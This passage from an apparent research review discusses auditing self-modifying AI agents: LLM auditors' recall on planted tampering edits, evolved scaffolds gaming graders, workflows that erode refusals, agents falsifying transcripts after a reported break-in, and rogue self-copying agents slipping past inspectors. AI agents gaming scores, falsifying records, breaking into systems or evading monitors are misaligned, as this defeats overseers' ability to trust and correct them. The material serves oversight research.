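The researchers classified each tampering edit by what the changed code did, such as running tasks, evaluating them or recording results, and by the obligation the edit broke. They paired each one with a harmless edit, inserted the edits into a real diff, and gave language models the diff along with the earlier versions of the files. The models judged lines that the researchers pointed out in one task, and had to find the tampering themselves in a harder one.

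Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of lines it had been pointed to, with an accuracy of 90.4%. The weakest model managed 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. When the models had to locate the edits, recall ranged from 24.8% to 86.7% among those that worked from a prompt alone. Someone inspecting a lineage faces this harder task, because nobody marks the suspicious lines in advance. The table shows three of the auditors:

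| Auditor | Recall on planted tampering | False-positive rate on planted harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, after extra training | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The extra training raised the recall of Qwen, a much smaller model, from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the model also flagged four out of five harmless edits. Recall is therefore not meaningful on its own. Qwen could serve as a first filter only if something more selective checked the edits it flagged.

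The researchers also tried fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word fragments. It was 56.2% accurate, so tampering has no telltale words that a reader could search for. The marker removal fits this result, since its most prominent new words are "structured format".

All the auditors were worse at naming the obligation a tampering edit had violated than at spotting the edit. Even after extra training, Qwen named the right obligation for only 50.7% of the tampering edits it judged. The scoring slightly exaggerates this weakness, because edits an auditor missed also counted as wrongly named. Still, a reviewer who receives a correct alarm with the wrong reason may check the wrong thing and dismiss the alarm.

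Planted edits may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, designed a similar test for a related problem, edits that fit a scaffold to the search's own tasks. They sorted the planted edits by how much a diff gives away:

- The most obvious contain a revealing piece of text, such as the identifier of a test task.
- Subtler ones depend on a feature that happens to occur only in the search's tasks, or on a number tuned to them.
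- The subtlest follow a policy that sounds sensible in general but is true only of those tasks.

They also included harmless edits that look suspicious, such as a generally useful check with the benchmark's name in a comment. Without these edits, an auditor could get a low false-positive rate just by recognising clearly harmless code. Yu and colleagues warn that this kind of test covers only the failures its designers thought of. The tampering audit has the same limit, because its planted edits came from the researchers' own categories.

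### The audit of published runs

The audit's researchers then used GPT 5.6 Luna to search the released records of five systems. They chose Luna because it cost about 3% as much as Sol on the locating task. Earlier sections covered two of the systems, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine. HyperAgents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. AFlow searches for better workflows written as code. ScientistOne, an automated research system, doesn't evolve its scaffold, but its agents can change the files and settings they work with.

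| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Where findings were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running tasks (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running tasks (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

The figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine is surprising because its developers reviewed the changes in their experiments and, apart from the marker removal used to cheat on the check, reported only attempts to improve coding. The marker removal is unlikely to explain the difference, because it happened in a side experiment and the audit covered only each system's main runs.

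Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful or malicious behaviour, while the auditor also flagged edits that made a log less complete. A developer could correctly judge such an edit to be a clumsy attempt to improve a tool. The rest of the disagreement depends on how many of Luna's findings were correct.

### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna's false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to a single planted edit, but the audit counted an iteration as tampered if it contained even one finding. An iteration with many harmless edits gives the auditor many chances to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *k* harmless edits is

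1 − (1 − 0.063)ᵏ

| Harmless edits in the iteration | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 73% |

With ten harmless edits per iteration, Luna would therefore report tampering in nearly half the iterations of a system that never tampered. By the same formula, false alarms alone would produce AFlow's rate at about 3 harmless edits per iteration, the Darwin Gödel Machine's at about 15, and ADAS's at about 29. ADAS writes a whole new program each time, so its high rate could partly reflect how much new code the auditor had to judge.

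This calculation is only illustrative. A real diff doesn't divide neatly into separate edits. Luna read each iteration in a single call, so its errors within an iteration are probably related. A mistake about a file's purpose may lead it to flag several harmless edits there, or none. The harmless edits in the test were also counterparts of tampering edits, and Luna might make fewer mistakes on everyday changes that look less like tampering.

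The ADAS results also don't look like random errors. If findings were scattered by chance at an average of 1.12 per iteration, about 33% of iterations should have none (e^−1.12), but only 15.4% had none. This regularity could come from a real fault that the system keeps repeating or from a harmless pattern that Luna consistently misjudged.

Luna also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher than the published ones. Suppose each iteration were a single edit. The true share of tampered iterations would then be

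(share flagged − 0.063) / (0.749 − 0.063)

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this gives 83%, well above the published 63.1%. For ADAS, it gives 114%, which is impossible, so an ADAS iteration doesn't behave like one planted edit. Depending on the assumptions, the published rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine could be far too high or somewhat too low. The ranking of the systems is also uncertain because their iterations differ in size.

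The researchers inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand to check whether its performance on planted edits carried over to natural ones. Checking flagged lines can reveal false alarms, but finding what Luna missed would require closely reading the code it didn't flag. The rates in the table are Luna's own counts and are best treated as the number of edits that deserve a second look.

False alarms matter even more when a search acts on them automatically. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, in which a separate agent reads every successful program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars flagged programs from becoming parents, which prevents one with an inflated score from taking over the population. But if such a screen had Luna's error rate and each variant contained ten new harmless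 edits, it would discard about half of the legitimate variants. Variants with tampering that the screen missed could still become parents.

Comparing scores without inspecting the code is another way to estimate how often searches go wrong. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) reports thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly improved a program, with one set of tests visible to the agent and another held back. The visible result improved without the real one improving in 73.8% of optimisations on code for graphics processors and 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems. These rates make widespread score-gaming plausible, but they don't confirm the audit's figures. The agents were improving ordinary programs rather than scaffolds, and a gain can fail to carry over because of overfitting or luck, even when the code contains nothing an auditor would call tampering.

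### Findings that stay in a lineage

The audit also traced how long findings lasted. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Those final agents averaged 5.2 and 3.5 findings respectively, compared with 1.0 for ScientistOne and 0.3 for AFlow. The researchers couldn't reconstruct the ancestry of the ADAS agents from the released records.

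Someone who reads only the latest diffs could therefore miss the harmful edit. The stacked reminders in *HarnessX* pose a similar problem, but here a single early edit can be enough to cause harm.

The persistence of findings doesn't show that tampering helped these agents win. Six edits lead to the best SWE-bench agent. At the overall average of 1.18 findings per iteration, six edits would introduce about seven findings, but the best agents had an average of 3.5. The comparison is rough, because the 3.5 is averaged over several runs and later edits may have removed some findings, but it gives no sign that selection favoured tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Findings, including false alarms, can persist simply because the search doesn't select against them, as inert code does.

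Selecting for a score can be followed by less cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrote the scaffold of a research agent. The researchers then tested agents from the lineage on code for graphics processors, which the selection hadn't used. The original agent exploited the measurement in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. This suggests that drift towards cheating isn't inevitable, but with so few cases the differences between successive agents could be noise, and the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the change.

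### Exploits that appear only in what the agent does

Reading diffs works best when the exploit edits recognisable scoring or recording code. Yu and colleagues describe a variant whose exploit was harder to locate. They evolved scaffolds for a coding agent on SecRepoBench, where the agent's code has to pass functional tests and resist an attack. With the original scaffold, the code did both on 46.7% of the 30 tasks used in the search. In one version of the search, the model that wrote the edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any offspring that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. One variant scored 100% on both function and security.

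The researchers then read the code the agent had written during the tasks and found that it was insecure. The scaffold had not altered the grader. After every edit, the system restored all the files that define the scoring, and each test ran in an isolated container. An auditor who looked only for interference with those files would have found none.

When the researchers removed these protections in another test, the agent tampered with the file that grades it and scored 100% on everything. Restoring the files prevents this kind of tampering and is more dependable than relying on a reader to spot it. But it doesn't stop a scaffold from learning to pass the tests without having the property they are meant to measure.

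Yu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on this benchmark and found exploits that were easy to see in the code. One agent assumed that every fault was the same kind of memory error, reached through code that decodes text, and sent all its repairs down that path. Security rose from 56.7% to 76.7% on the tasks used in the search but stayed at 46.7% on unfamiliar kinds of fault. A reader would recognise the assumption as a problem only if they knew that the agent would meet other faults.

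Code can also mislead when a familiar word no longer has its usual meaning. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. One said the system had created a new kind of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". Someone reading the rest of that program would see an ordinary request for a list's length and have no reason to question the answer. Before each search, a model checked the setup for common loopholes, which helped, but exploits still often emerged during the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes them as very hard to foresee, and one user said closing the loopholes takes a lot of effort.

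### Harm to people

The evidence so far concerns corrupted measurement. Removing the markers made an agent look more honest than it was, and the tampering audit counted edits that undermine how a system runs, evaluates or records its variants. People could be harmed later if they trusted the false results, but neither shows an agent treating anyone badly. An agent can also become more dangerous to people while its scoring remains sound.

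Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found an example in AFlow, the system with the fewest findings per iteration in the tampering audit. They used it to evolve a workflow for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, starting from a single request to a model. After 20 iterations, they gave the original and the best evolved workflow requests for malicious software from a safety benchmark:

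| | Original workflow | Evolved workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Shao and colleagues write that the evolved workflow "appeared innocuous". It has the model generate three solutions and choose the best. The harm came from the selection step, which favoured the more detailed answer. In one case, the model rejected a harmless simulation in favour of a program that really communicated with an attacker's server.

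This effect can almost eliminate refusals without anyone adding a harmful instruction. Suppose the model refuses a request 36.3% of the time, the three attempts are independent, and the selecting step takes any answer over a refusal. The workflow would then refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. The attempts can't have been fully independent, since a model tends to refuse the same requests repeatedly, so something else in the workflow probably also lowered the rate.

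The best agents from ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine also make several attempts and choose among them. An inspector who saw this pattern in a diff would recognise it as a standard way to improve accuracy. Only a test with harmful requests would show whether it had weakened the agent's refusals. In the tampering audit, some of AFlow's final agents, including those evolved on HumanEval, had no findings in their ancestry. They came from different runs, but a clean audit result is little evidence of how an agent will respond to a request for malware.

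Once Shao and colleagues knew the cause, they added an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer, but the attack success rate fell only from 83.1% to 77.5%. Knowing which part of a scaffold causes harm therefore doesn't guarantee an easy repair.

Useful and harmful changes can also occur together. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. These agents were more useful than non-evolving agents on ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 settings, but caused more harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21. A skill saved from a single successful run can contain both a helpful workflow and an unsafe step. A reviewer who approved new skills because they improved performance would often approve the unsafe step too.

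A harmful lesson that an agent learns may look like good service. In one simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent stored its past interactions and consulted them when answering new requests. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with satisfied customers. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. The stored record would be easy to read, and most people could recognise the harm once they saw the agent giving away refunds. But to predict the harm from the memory alone, they would have to guess that the agent would generalise from one good rating.

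### Telling the auditor what to look for

Language models could also search a scaffold for such dangers, but they may need explicit instructions to do so. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn the samples into tools. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of six models, refused 7.28% of the samples. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first and refuse anything unsafe, it refused 69.0%.

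The instruction helped a lot, but almost a third of the malicious samples still got through. All the samples were malicious, so the experiment can't show how many harmless projects the more cautious model would have rejected. The researchers had also inserted the dangerous code on purpose, which gave the model something definite to find. In AFlow's workflow, the step that chose the most detailed answer was ordinary code that worked as intended, so an auditor looking for malicious lines would have found nothing to flag.

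## What an inspector loses when a lineage is found outside the laboratory

The tampering audit could trace findings back through a lineage because researchers had released their search records. An inspector who finds an evolved agent on a rented server might have only that copy.

An AI agent might copy itself to new machines without permission, and its copies might come to differ in their prompts or code. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a population of such agents, but a fictional timeline of rogue replication based on *AI 2027* describes one. In it, the agents appear in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases capable models, and number about 100,000 by November. About 70% of them earn money, 20% carry out cyberattacks and 3% pursue destructive goals. In 2027, copies of a leaked model replace most of them, and the population reaches about a million.

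Copies would vary if each agent could edit its own scaffold. Copies that obtained more money or computing power could make more copies of themselves, so success at spreading would replace a benchmark score as the basis for selection.

### The missing records

An inspector in a laboratory can rebuild the ancestors from the final text and a full set of diffs, or work out the diffs from the ancestors. Losing one of these does little damage, but outside the laboratory both could be missing, along with much else:

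| Missing record | Comprehension | Score explanation | Harm recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestors and diffs | The reader has to make sense of the whole scaffold at once | There is no earlier version to measure a gain against | Deleted safety rules leave no trace |
| Scores | Little changes | The inspector doesn't know what made the variant successful | No sudden jump prompts a closer look |
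| Edit notes | The reader loses a hint, though sometimes a misleading one | The intended purpose of an edit is unknown | A note can no longer expose a mismatch with the code |
| Ability to rerun | Nobody can check predictions | Ablation is impossible | Harm that appears only in behaviour goes unnoticed |

Good records make an agent's history easier to inspect. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes Hope, an agent that has been rewriting its own code since February 2026 while its operators keep the power to stop it. By 6 August, it had made 1,085 recorded changes to itself, and its code had grown to 175,755 lines. At ten minutes per change, reading the whole history would take about 180 hours. Someone with only the latest copy would need about 350 hours to read it at 500 lines an hour, and would still not know what earlier versions contained.

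An inspector may find a complete scaffold but not the model that ran it. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to choose its own model provider can change how readily it refuses requests without changing what users see. A file on the server might name the model, but the provider could have replaced or withdrawn it. The websites and services the agent used may also have changed. Zhou and colleagues point out that such changes limit how exactly anyone can repeat a coding agent's earlier runs, even with a record of the software versions.

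### One copy or two

Suppose investigators recover a copy of an agent that sells translations to pay for its servers. Its prompt has 60 sentences, including these:

> Sign every message as Marlow Translations. If a job is running late, keep the client satisfied.

The inspectors connect the copy of the agent to a similar model in a sealed environment and give it 200 test translation jobs that will run late. In 34% of them, the agent delivers an unfinished translation and calls it complete. To find the cause, the inspectors could delete each sentence of the prompt in turn, but that would take 60 more sets of runs, and the cause might be in the code.

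Now suppose they also recover a related copy that differs in only two places. Its prompt says to tell the client when a late job will be ready, and its code makes one draft instead of three. The investigators can test every combination of these differences with four sets of runs. All the results here are invented:

| Instruction for late jobs | Drafts | Unfinished work called complete |
|---|---|---|
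| "keep the client satisfied" | 3 | 34% |
| "keep the client satisfied" | 1 | 33% |
| "tell the client when it will be ready" | 3 | 4% |
| "tell the client when it will be ready" | 1 | 4% |

The instruction clearly causes the false claims, and the number of drafts has little effect on them. But the investigators still can't tell whether the lineage became more deceptive or more honest, because they don't know which instruction came first.

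A third copy could help identify the original wording. Suppose all three copies descend separately from the same ancestor, and each sentence has a 5% chance of changing along each branch. Suppose also that the third copy, like the second, tells clients when a job will be ready. If that was the original wording, only the first copy's sentence changed. If the original was "keep the client satisfied", the other two copies must have changed independently to the same new wording. One change is at least 19 times as likely as two (0.05 × 0.95² compared with 0.05² × 0.95). This comparison doesn't hold if the second and third copies share a more recent ancestor, because a single change in that ancestor would explain both.

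Comparing copies also draws attention away from what they share. All three might sign as Marlow Translations, which hides from clients that they are dealing with an AI, but no diff between them would show that line. Copies can inherit tampering from an early ancestor, so the shared text needs checking too. Comparison becomes less useful as copies diverge, because hundreds of differences narrow the search much less than two would.

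### Decoding self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida

Biologists have a similar problem with missing ancestors. *Digital Organisms* (2021), a summary of research on evolving programs, lists extinct intermediate forms, an imperfect fossil record and incomplete knowledge of how genes and development produce complex features as obstacles to tracing how those features evolved. Some researchers have therefore studied evolution in small programs that copy themselves.

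Thomas Ray built one such system, Tierra, around 1990. It introduced random errors into the programs and removed mainly older ones when memory filled up. There was no benchmark, so programs succeeded by leaving more copies. The first program had 80 instructions, 48 of which perform no operation (Ray, 1995). Deleting these as inert code would have broken the program, because they stand in groups of four that mark twelve places in it, and it uses these marks to find its own beginning and end and to call its copying procedure.

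Long programs took more time to copy. In one series of experiments that favoured small size, programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, whereas evolved agent code usually grows. Ray could often work out what the new programs did. One, with 45 instructions, was a parasite that used a neighbour's copying procedure because it had none of its own. It could not reproduce alone, so someone who tested it in isolation could have mistaken it for broken. A recovered AI agent might similarly depend on other copies or outside services that the inspector doesn't have.

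The Avida experiments came closer to a complete analysis. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra running time for performing logic functions. The hardest function, called EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where only EQU earned extra time.

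Avida recorded every ancestor, so the researchers could trace the line of descent from the original program to a successful one. In the population they studied most closely, the function EQU first appeared at step 111. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing and checked which functions the program could still perform. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them destroyed that function.

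Across the populations, the first programs with EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. Someone with only the parent and offspring would quickly find the change that completed the function, but might wrongly conclude that this change alone produced it. The removals showed how much of the older code the function depended on. No particular intermediate stage was essential, so lineages could reach the same function by different routes.

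These programs were easier to decode than an AI agent because they were short and each instruction had an exact meaning that didn't depend on a language model. The researchers also had the original program, could repeat a run exactly, and had a clear test of whether a function worked. But a small set of instructions doesn't always keep programs simple. In *An Approach to the Synthesis*, Ray argues that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity.

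### What investigators reconstructed after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The investigation of the break-in shows how much people can learn about unfamiliar AI agents from incomplete records, although these agents were mostly parallel runs of one research model, not an evolved lineage.

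*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

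At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, they traced 3 to the agent that wrote them, and a later search by OpenAI found 6. With the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. The second sample covered all topics, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the extra transcripts clearly helped. The investigators also learned from them that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage of a joint project as they had thought.

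Some gaps remained even with OpenAI's cooperation:

- The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.
- At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found ways to make the record of a command differ from what really ran. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
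- OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not query it to test their explanations.
- They never worked out what some phrases in the messages meant, such as "bind forge".
- They relied heavily on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, and it made mistakes. In one case, it described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that the change was deceptive.

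The investigation also shows why a feature shared by two copies may not come from a common ancestor. Two agents independently created mailboxes where others could leave them messages. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and copied the design. Wijk and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had the agents' written reasoning and the approximate order of events. With only the mailboxes, an inspector could easily have assumed that all three had the same origin.

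### When people remove what looks harmful

The agents in the Hugging Face case falsified records mainly to fool an automated scorer they believed would read them. But harmful variants in a lineage could also become harder to recognise without any agent trying to hide. Discarding prompts that openly state an exploit, or removing only the rogue copies that look harmful, could have this effect.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, of which 800 are harmless, 160 are harmful in an obvious way and 40 are harmful in a subtle way. In each round, inspectors examine every copy and remove 90% of the obvious cases, 15% of the subtle ones and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Each survivor then makes one more copy of the same kind. The harmful copies change as follows:

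| Start of round | Obvious | Subtle | Total harmful | Inspectors' recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 75% |
| 2 | 32 | 68 | 100 | 39% |
| 3 | 6 | 116 | 122 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 | 197 | 198 | 15% |

The inspectors are as skilled as before, but their recall falls because they have already removed most of the harmful copies they can recognise. By the fourth round, there are almost as many harmful copies as at the start. Inspection still helps, because harmless copies multiply faster and the harmful share falls from 20% to about 3.5%. But recall measured on the original population would greatly overstate the share of the remaining harmful copies that people would catch.

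This result requires several conditions:

- Some harmful variants look less harmful than others.
- Copies inherit the features that make them look that way.
- People find and remove enough copies for appearance to affect survival.
- Survivors have time to reproduce between inspections.
- Looking harmless doesn't reduce reproduction so much that it cancels out the advantage.

One objection is that computers can copy files exactly. If a rogue agent never edited its scaffold, selection would have no new prompts or code to act on, though copies could still behave differently in different settings. Tierra and Avida introduced errors deliberately. Working agents such as Hope can make many changes to themselves, but Hope does so in a supervised project with reviews and backups. A rogue copy that broke itself with a bad edit might disappear.

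Harmful behaviour might also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that cheats its clients could lose income and make fewer copies than an honest one, even if nobody inspected its code. Whether selection favours harm therefore depends on how agents obtain money and computing power, and no real rogue population exists in which to measure this.

People can also use removal methods that don't depend on how an agent's prompts or code look. They could shut down every copy that runs without permission, or remove all close relatives of a copy known to be harmful. A model provider could cut off the accounts that the agents use. This would work best if the agents depended on a few providers, and less well if they could switch to a model on their own machines.

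Inspectors could also change their tests from round to round. In the example, subtle cases survive because the inspectors miss the same 85% every time. If another test caught half of the subtle cases, their number would stop growing, since each survivor makes only one copy per round. But tests of behaviour can also miss cases, and repeated removal could favour agents that behave well only under conditions like those of the tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that training similarly rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem.

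Automated review creates a similar risk inside a supervised project. Language models recently blocked 63.5% of Hope's attempts to edit itself. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. If Hope revises a blocked edit until it passes, the remaining edits will tend to be ones the reviewers accept, whether or not they are safe. Hope's operators can still apply a better test to the history, while someone with a single rogue copy could test only that copy's current code.
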